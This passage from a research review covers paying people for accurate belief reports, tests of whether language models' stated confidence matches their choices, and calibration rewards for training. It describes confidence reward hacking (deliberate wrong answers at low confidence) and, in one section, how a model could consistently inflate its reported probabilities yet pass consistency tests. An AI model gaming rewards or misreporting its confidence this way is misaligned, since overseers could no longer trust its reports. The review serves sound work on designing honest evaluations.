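The original conclusion holds without payoff numbers, but with them a researcher would find no significant gender gap in confidence (p = 0.523) and would conclude that confidence does not help explain why men compete more.

The comparison is not conclusive. The groups had only 74 and 68 people, and the two confidence gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so the difference could be chance. The gap in choosing the tournament was also larger in the second group before the analysis accounted for beliefs. A study of 263 people by Recalde and Vesterlund (2022), which Danz and colleagues cite, provides some support. Its participants only had to guess their rank, and accounting for confidence reduced the tournament gap from 28 to 19 points,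 much as in the group that saw no numbers.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

The Pittsburgh experiments varied what people knew about their payment, but had no unpaid group. Danz and colleagues accept that earlier research generally favors paying. In the studies they cite, payment rules that in theory reward truthful answers did better than rules that don't, and both did better than not paying.

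*Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared unpaid questions with five payment methods in a simple two-player game. The payment methods did not differ from one another, but paid reports predicted participants' own behavior better than unpaid ones. This favors payment under the working definition of belief, which rests on how people act. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Healy and Kagel list two earlier comparisons of the quadratic rule with unpaid questions. Armantier and Treich found the rule better, while Offerman and Sonnemans (2004) found no difference.

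Online experiments give less support to complicated payments. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared the binarized rule and probability matching with a flat fee that did not depend on the answer. The questions covered given probabilities, factual knowledge and what other people know. For given probabilities, average accuracy was the same under all three methods. The flat fee took the least time, and participants found probability matching the hardest to understand. But for beliefs that people had to form themselves, the flat fee produced the most answers of exactly 50%. Such answers can be a way to avoid thinking, so payments that depended on the answer may have encouraged some effort.

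In January 2026, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon reported a worse result for payment in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. The study again gave participants the probabilities, and they made larger errors under the binarized rule than when simply asked. Probability matching also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. People with good numerical skills made fewer errors under probability matching, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research center that published the study, participants who found probability matching difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen under the binarized rule.

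These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. If the answer is already on the screen, payment can improve little, and a complicated rule adds another source of error. Payment can motivate people to think when they have to form a belief themselves.

### What to tell participants

In the urn task, students reported most accurately when they knew that truthful reports paid best but did not see the payoff table. Describing the payment procedure in words at the start, without numbers, worked about as well. With the description, 24.5% of reports were false, which was not significantly different from the 21.7% without it, and there was no significant pull toward 50%. Healy and Kagel give similar advice, although they don't think hiding the payoffs is necessary. They would use a price list, explain it only in the instructions, and tell participants that reporting truthfully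 maximizes their expected earnings.

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending this. Incentives should lead people who understand them to report truthfully, but here people reported more truthfully when they understood less. Every group saw the statement about payment, so it is also unclear whether it made any difference, and simply asking might have worked as well. The benefit may not last either, because the students in the feedback version began with the same statement and misreported more as they learned what their answers earned.

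Experimenters can also ask a less precise question with a larger penalty for a false answer. For example, they can ask which outcome is most likely and pay only if that outcome occurs. If a theory predicts that people will change their behavior when a probability exceeds 30%, it may be enough to ask whether they think it does.

The evidence for leaving out the payoff table is weaker when people form the beliefs themselves, but it still favors leaving it out. Without the table, students revising their guesses were less likely to report exactly 50%, and the confidence reports in the gender study led to the same conclusion as the original experiment. The case for paying participants is stronger for these beliefs than for given probabilities, because unpaid participants more often report 50% and their reports predict their behavior less well. The best-supported approach is therefore to pay for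 accuracy, say truthfully that an honest report pays best, and leave out the table. None of these experiments could check such reports against what people believed, so how honest they are remains uncertain.

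## Do a model's reports respond to stakes and match its own choices?

Asking people what they believe can change how they then act, which makes it hard to check their reports against their choices. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by asking for a probability and a decision separately, each in a new conversation. They can repeat this hundreds of times and check whether the decisions are consistent with the reported probabilities.

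They can also describe a payoff in the prompt, rather than apply a reward in training, and see whether the answers change.

### Penalties for wrong answers

In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced a test called RiskEval. The prompt offers one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and it takes away λ points for a wrong answer. If the model gives its answer a probability c of being right, the expected score from answering is

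c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with penalties of up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt gave the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for an answer and a confidence.

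Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more differed by more than 0.017 from its average over all penalties. An honest report shouldn't have changed, because the score did not depend on the confidence the model stated. The better reading is in the paper's appendix, which calls the flat confidence desirable, while the abstract presents it as a failure to consider costs. In the delegation game described earlier, where the fee depended on the reported confidence, the reports went up.

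The models' decisions should have changed with the penalty for a wrong answer, but the models rarely abstained even when the penalty was very high. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if a program applied the threshold |
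|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |

A model's decisions can fit its stated confidence even when that confidence is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that reports near certainty about everything can answer every question and be consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best fit of the ten models, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.73.

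The last column shows how each model would have scored if a program had decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. All ten models would have scored higher, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. This test is weak evidence for that conclusion, because all ten would still have lost points on average, whereas abstaining every time would have scored zero. The scores improved because the program answered fewer questions, not because it picked out the answers worth giving.

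The researchers also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference. However, both versions of the prompt also said "Provide your best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer.

If a model chose by expected score, answering when the penalty for an error is 100 would imply that it gave its answer at least a 0.99 probability of being correct. But a model that answers whatever the penalty may be ignoring the penalty, in which case its choices are not evidence of what it believes. Wang and colleagues accept that a model's decisions may follow an internal probability that its stated confidence does not capture.

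### Payoffs that depend on the report

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, ran a small pilot in which models expressed their confidence by betting. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) read short descriptions of the six and predicted which questions each model had answered correctly. In the control condition, they only said yes or no. In the betting condition, they also had 1,000,000 imaginary coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning that amount if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. Each predictor did three runs per condition, so each condition had 5,400 predictions in total.

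Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.089). Larger bets were right more often:

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

The stakes therefore contained information about confidence, but they were not probabilities. If a predictor assigns probability p to being right, its expected gain is (2p − 1) times the stake. As with the linear rule, the expected gain is linear in the stake, so to maximize its expected coins within its budget, a predictor should put the maximum on its most confident predictions and almost nothing on the rest.

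Part of the pattern may also come from timing. The predictors learned the results after each of the four rounds. Their accuracy in the betting condition rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, while the coins available at the start of a round grew from 1 million to an average of 4.3 million. They therefore had more coins to bet when they were predicting better. Much of their task was to learn which models were weak. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A predictor who always bet on the four and against the two would have been right 86% of the time.

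Todasco describes the pilot as exploratory. It used one kind of question and a currency that gave the models little incentive, and Qwen replaced a planned predictor that never completed a betting run. The control condition didn't ask for a probability, so the pilot can't show whether bets are more informative than a plain question about confidence.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that named squared error as the loss. The second prompt is closer to the payment rules used with people. Answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 differed between the two prompts about as much as they did when the ordinary prompt was repeated. The difference was substantially larger for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model.

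Numerical payoff tables made people's reports less accurate, but the stronger models here show no sign of a comparable effect. These models may already report their beliefs, in which case naming a proper scoring rule in the prompt shouldn't change their answers, or they may ignore the rule.

### Does the report explain the decision?

Yamin and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. To avoid assuming anything about what the model values, they looked for conditions that must hold whatever its values are.

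One condition is that the report should contain everything the model's decision reveals about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The decisions separate a group with a 50% rate of disease from one with a 17% rate, although the report was the same for everyone. The model must have used information that it left out of the reports.

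The other condition is that choices should shift in order as the report rises. The models in this study could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Let d be how much more valuable an action is when the patient has the condition than when the patient doesn't, and let q(p) be how often the model chooses that action when it reports a probability p. The average

Σ q(p) × d

over the three actions should never fall as p rises. Because the researchers don't know the values of d, they search for any set that makes the average rise. The model fails only if no such set exists.

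Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rational choice that allows for noise, caution and a preference for default actions. The agent's values may depend on the action and the outcome, but not on other details of the case. Those details can then affect the choice only by changing the belief, so once we know the belief, knowing the choice doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. Conversely, Yamin and colleagues prove that if the reports and decisions meet both conditions, some agent of this kind who really held the reported beliefs would produce the same data.

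The researchers used four medical tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built for children with fever or crying. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the report alone, and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by these amounts:

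| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 15% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but on the heart disease task every model's decisions contained a good deal of information that was missing from its reports.

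The models did better on the ordering test. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the expected order. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated it.

Recalibrating the reports did not remove their failures on the information test, because the test doesn't depend on the scale. If a model always wrote 90% when its belief was 70%, and gave every other belief its own number too, the reports would still contain all the information in the beliefs. The failures must have another cause, such as random variation in the reports or a model using one number for several beliefs.

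### One belief behind many choices

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder took a more flexible approach, treating each answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of a hidden belief. They asked whether one hidden number per case could explain all 16 answers.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who has a secret role, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

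Three of the 16 prompts asked for the probability, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, and the rest presented four decision problems in three ways each:

| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 2 times as much as a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as much |
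| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as much |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times as much |

A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking if p × r is at least 1 − p, or equivalently if p is at least 1/(r + 1). An agent that maximizes its expected score should therefore make the same choice in all three columns of a row.

The statistical model links the hidden belief z to each yes-or-no decision by

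log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely. The values of α and β are fixed for each prompt, and only z varies from case to case. The stated probability sets the scale, because the model assumes that it equals z on average.

For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from probability reports predicted decisions well, and beliefs inferred from decisions predicted reports. When two cases had different answers, the prediction put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for a domain or a way of presenting the decision that the researchers had left out of the fit. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

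One stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power, measured as improvement over chance. For example, if all the other answers together rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 86% correctly, the share is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 90%.

Weaker models often needed a higher belief to take an action when the prompt described it as a bet than when it gave an explicit threshold, so an observer who inferred their beliefs from bets alone would get lower numbers. Caution about risk could also explain this, so Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational. In the strongest models, the effects of presentation largely disappeared, and the decision thresholds were close to the instructed ones.

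A model's belief can also differ between conversations. For each of 30 cases per domain, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five chains of reasoning, and asked for a probability five times after each chain. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the chains. This may explain some of the failures in the medical study, which took reports and decisions from separate conversations. Even if a model reported its belief honestly in one conversation, it might have reasoned its way to a different belief in the other.

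### Bets, searches and changed answers

The least favorable evidence comes from *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025). In tests of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models, the models' actions often contradicted their stated or measured confidence.

In one experiment, the models gave probabilities for future events and then bet on the same events at odds from the forecasting site Metaculus. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market odds imply 40%, it should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favored, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more often than not. The bets weren't random, since about 90% of them went the same way whether the goal was to maximize expected money or the expected logarithm of money.

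To check that the models understood the task, the researchers had them bet on a fair coin that the market priced at 25% or 75% for heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this perfectly. But a model could pass this check by always betting on the cheaper side without comparing the price with its belief, and on real events that habit would often produce bets against its own forecasts. The models also had not seen the market price when they gave their probabilities, so a model might reasonably move its belief toward the price. This alone would make its bets smaller but would not reverse them.

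In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They usually searched less when they were more confident, as they should, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. When a user told the models that their answers were wrong, they were again only moderately more likely to keep the answers they were confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent on this test, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

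Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more consistently with their confidence. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across the experiments, although this is a rough estimate because there were only seven models. Pal and colleagues also found that verbalized and sampling-consistency confidence were about equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.13 and 0.12, but scored 0.36 and 0.61 for consistency with actions. This comparison is unfair to verbalized confidence, because the researchers used it in the betting and search experiments and used sampling only in the experiment where a user challenged the answer.

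They also found that asking for a confidence at the end of the first answer made three open models respond more consistently to a later challenge. On the sampling measure, consistency rose by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The confidence report may therefore influence a later choice in the same conversation, so an experimenter testing whether the two match should collect them in separate conversations.

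Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between a model's measured confidence and its actions. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides the action, or the model may have no stable belief. They think both are partly true.

### Does confidence cause the choice?

A model's confidence could match its choices because both depend on something else, such as question difficulty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to rule this out. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded token-probability confidence and, in a separate step, asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-level verbal scale. After collecting both measures, they presented the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

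GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 64% to 69%. Its earlier token confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or its topic and wording. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

Verbalized confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. A stated number can therefore reflect something that influences the model's choices and still be a poor indicator of accuracy, much as Kumaran found in the later study of commitment.

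For more direct evidence, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B as it answered. They averaged the activations separately for 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence questions, then used the difference to push the model toward higher or lower confidence. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

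This shows that the activations they changed affect abstention, but it's less clear that they represent confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to the abstain option, so the activations may partly represent a tendency to choose "abstain". The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence, because they measured that shift as probability moving from abstaining to answering, which is very close to the choice itself.

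In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. The models abstained more often as that percentage rose, but they didn't follow the instruction exactly. With a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o rarely made Gemma abstain. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%, and used the one with a 100% abstention rate. They also excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the choice. The results are good evidence about models that abstain, but they don't show that models generally abstain when they should.

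### Why the results differ

RiskEval found that models hardly used their stated confidence to make decisions, while Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicted the decisions of capable models well. The studies tested different kinds of decision. In RiskEval, the cautious choice was to withhold an answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a strong tendency to answer. Smolin and Wilder had models choose between two ordinary answers about a patient, a player or an experiment, and asked them to reason first.

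The payoffs were also very different. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds between 5% and 33%, while RiskEval's models failed most clearly at thresholds above 90%. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is 98% sure should abstain, so a small error in its confidence can lead it to the wrong decision.

The two studies also measured success differently. Smolin and Wilder's main measure compares cases in which the model made different choices, so a prompt drops out of the score if the model always makes the same choice in response to it. Always answering would give a model a poor score in RiskEval but would not affect this measure. Smolin and Wilder's estimates of the decision thresholds are a better check for this failure, and the strongest model did well on those.

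The models and their dates also matter. RiskEval used models available by January 2026, many of them small, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model was GPT-5.6 Terra, and weaker models in their study were much less consistent. But newer models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models in RiskEval, often abstained when the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe. Only DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both RiskEval and Smolin and Wilder's study, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

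The evidence supports using a capable model's stated probability to predict its choices in tasks like those Smolin and Wilder tested, but not relying on the model to abstain when its stated confidence is too low. If abstaining matters, it is safer to check that the stated confidence is accurate enough for the decision and then have a program apply the threshold.

### Why consistent misreporting can pass

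Suppose a model's beliefs about a set of cases are all below 50%, and it reports double each one, so that a belief of 10% is reported as 20%. The reports are in the same order as the beliefs, and each report still corresponds to one belief. If the model's decisions follow its real beliefs, it will pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests even though every report is twice the model's real belief.

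An instructed threshold can expose this kind of exaggeration. If the prompt says to screen patients with at least a 20% chance of kidney disease, a model that reports 40% when it believes 20%, but acts on its belief, will start screening when its report reaches 40%. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model acted close to the instructed thresholds, which is evidence against such simple exaggeration. But if a model did start at 40%, we couldn't tell whether it was exaggerating or was reporting honestly and being more cautious about screening than instructed. The same problem arises when we infer people's beliefs from their choices among bets.

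A model could also base its decisions on the inflated number. It would then start screening when its report reached 20%, as instructed, and its reports and choices would match. Under the working definition of belief, the inflated number would count as the model's belief because it explains how the model acts in the test. If the model acted on a different number elsewhere, the test would not reveal it.

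Yamin and colleagues therefore say that passing their tests is closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving that the model believes it. The delegation game could detect shading because the prompt gave the model the true odds. When a model has to form the belief itself, the prompt provides no odds to compare with its report.

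## Can one training reward secure both right answers and honest confidence?

A trainer who wants honest confidence might use a strictly proper scoring rule as the training reward. For a fixed event, such as rain tomorrow, this rule gives the highest expected score for reporting the probability one actually believes. But here the event is "this answer is right", and the model can affect it by choosing the answer.

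Rewarding only a low Brier score can favor a useless answer over the model's best guess. If that guess has a 0.3 chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Answering "banana" with 0% confidence has an error of zero, because the answer is wrong and the stated confidence is perfectly accurate.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it confidence reward hacking when a model answers wrongly or not at all, with low confidence, because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. If the model happens to produce a few hopeless answers with 0% confidence and they score well, training will make such answers more common.

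### Paying people for confidence in their own answers

Economists face the same problem when they ask participants how sure they are of a choice they have just made. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out when a researcher can reward a truthful report without changing the choice. In their model, the participant first chooses an action and then reports a belief that may depend on it. A question is incentivizable if some payment scheme meets two conditions:

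- The truth is the participant's only best report.
- The participant's best actions are the same as they would be without the belief question.

For confidence in a multiple-choice answer, whether a scheme meets the second condition depends on the payment rule. Both the binarized scoring rule and probability matching reward the truth about a fixed event. But an honest participant's chance of winning the prize varies differently with the chance that the answer is right:

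| Chance that the answer is right | Binarized scoring rule | Probability matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a deliberate error) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the binarized rule, even a participant who is 80% sure of an answer would do better on the confidence question by picking one they know to be wrong. Probability matching avoids this flaw because its payoff, (1 + p²)/2, rises with p, the probability that the chosen answer is right. The answer most likely to be right therefore also earns the highest confidence payment.

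Pęski and Stewart find this kind of distortion in Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on gender and competition, which paid participants a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. A participant who expected to lose the tournament could do badly on purpose, guess last place and collect the bonus.

Some questions about confidence distort participants' choice of answers under every payment scheme. On a test with several multiple-choice questions, a researcher can reward an estimate of the expected score without causing this distortion, but not an estimate of the probability that the score exceeds a cut-off. Pęski and Stewart give the extreme case of a test that asks the same question four times, with four options. A participant who picks a different option each time is certain to get exactly one right and can report 100% confidence in scoring at least one. Giving the most likely answer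 all four times would maximize the expected score.

### Adding a reward for being right

The usual way to train a reasoning model is to give it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this correctness reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

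y − (q − y)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

As under the quadratic rule, only the last term depends on the report, so an honest report still earns the highest average reward. That average is p², which rises with p, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average. The guess with a 0.3 chance of being right now earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberate error reported at 0% confidence earns 0.

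The RLCR reward creates the same incentive as probability matching, on a different scale. For any report and either outcome, it equals twice the chance of winning under probability matching, minus 1. With honest reporting, for example, the expected reward is 2 × (1 + p²)/2 − 1 = p².

The balance between the two parts of the reward is important. If the trainer doubles the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest report becomes

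p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1/2. The guess with a 0.3 chance now earns −0.12, so the deliberate error is better. For a general weight k on the Brier term, the honest reward is p − kp(1 − p), and a deliberate error never beats an honest attempt as long as k is at most 1. RLCR uses the largest safe weight.

RLCR also gives the model little reason to try hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a reward for correctness alone.

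These formulas assume that every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose instead that a grader gives partial credit x between 0 and 1, and the reward is x − (q − x)². With honest reporting, an answer that is certain to get half credit earns 0.5, while one with a 0.6 chance of full credit and a 0.4 chance of none earns only 0.36 on average, although its expected credit is higher. The squared error penalizes the second answer for being hard to predict. The reward 2qx − q² avoids this. It is identical to RLCR when x is 0 or 1, and with honest reporting its average is the square of the expected credit, which is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.36 for the second. This follows Pęski and Stewart's general advice to ask for the expected payoff instead of the probability of having made the best choice.

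### Why the log score needs a limit

Suppose the trainer replaces the Brier term with the logarithmic rule, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest report then has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.648. A deliberate error earns almost exactly zero if the stated confidence is close to zero. The table compares the three rewards under honest reporting:

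| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Double Brier term | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A bigger bonus for right answers lowers the threshold below which deliberate errors earn more reward, but it can't remove the problem. As p, the probability that the model's best answer is right, approaches zero, the expected bonus shrinks in proportion to p. The expected log penalty shrinks more slowly, so it exceeds the expected bonus when p is small enough, however large the bonus is. Damani and colleagues prove that a bonus large enough to prevent this exists only if the scoring rule limits the penalty for a right answer.

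Clipping helps because it limits how low a model's reported confidence can go. Tan and colleagues had models write a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it so that the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, or about 0.5%. They then multiplied the log term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. With this weight, a deliberate error no longer earns more than an honest answer at any confidence the model can express. Both steps are necessary. With clipping alone, an honest guess with p = 0.3 would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberate error at 0.5% confidence would earn −0.005.

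### A general test for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues let the reward be any pair of smooth functions of the confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call the pair non-hackable if it has three properties:

1. Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers the reward for a wrong one.
2. The honest report has the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward for an honest report, V(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p.

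The first property follows from the second, as Tan and colleagues also prove, so only the third is a new requirement for a proper scoring rule, and it is easy to check. When p changes, the honest report changes with it, but the change in the report has no first-order effect on the expected reward because honest reporting already maximizes that reward. The slope of V is therefore f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls as p increases, this difference is smallest at the bottom of the scale.

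A trainer using a proper scoring rule thus needs to check only whether, at a confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0. Doubling the Brier term violates it, because a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The log score also violates it, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. A reward for correctness alone meets the condition, since a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but it gives the model no reason to report any particular confidence. Tan and colleagues therefore call this reward weakly non-hackable and RLCR strictly non-hackable.

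In the earlier construction of scoring rules, any upward-curving function G gives a proper rule for a fixed event. If the model chooses the answer too, G must also never slope downward.

### Averaging over abstention thresholds

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reached a similar reward by a different route in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that ordinary grading encourages guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Their scheme uses the same arithmetic as the RiskEval test, but the grader announces the threshold t instead of the penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

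Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a model on this scheme directly. They drew a new threshold for each training question and put it in the prompt. The trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, refused about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

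They then removed the threshold from the prompt and asked the model for a confidence c. For every threshold up to c, the answer counts as an attempt, and for every threshold above c it counts as an abstention. The reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the points at each threshold so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the best decision unchanged. A right answer then earns 1 for a share c of the thresholds, plus the abstention points for the rest:

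c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt = c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²

where the integral runs from c to 1. A wrong answer earns −c + (c − c²) = −c². These are exactly the RLCR rewards. The random threshold does the same work as the random lottery in probability matching, so economists, RLCR's designers and the abstention researchers have all arrived at one incentive.

The average can weight some thresholds more than others. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is a weighted average of this kind, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. If the trainer averages the original penalties equally, without rescaling them, a right answer earns c and a wrong one c + ln(1 − c), a reward Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than RLCR does. An error at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with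 0.98 under RLCR. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a clipped log score that passes the test.

### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that training would include questions the model could not answer with certainty. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its own uncertainty and then stated a confidence. They compared this model with one trained on correctness alone, and repeated the experiment with mathematics questions and with other models.

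| Model, training data and test | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, same subject | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
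| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA, same task | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA, same task | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

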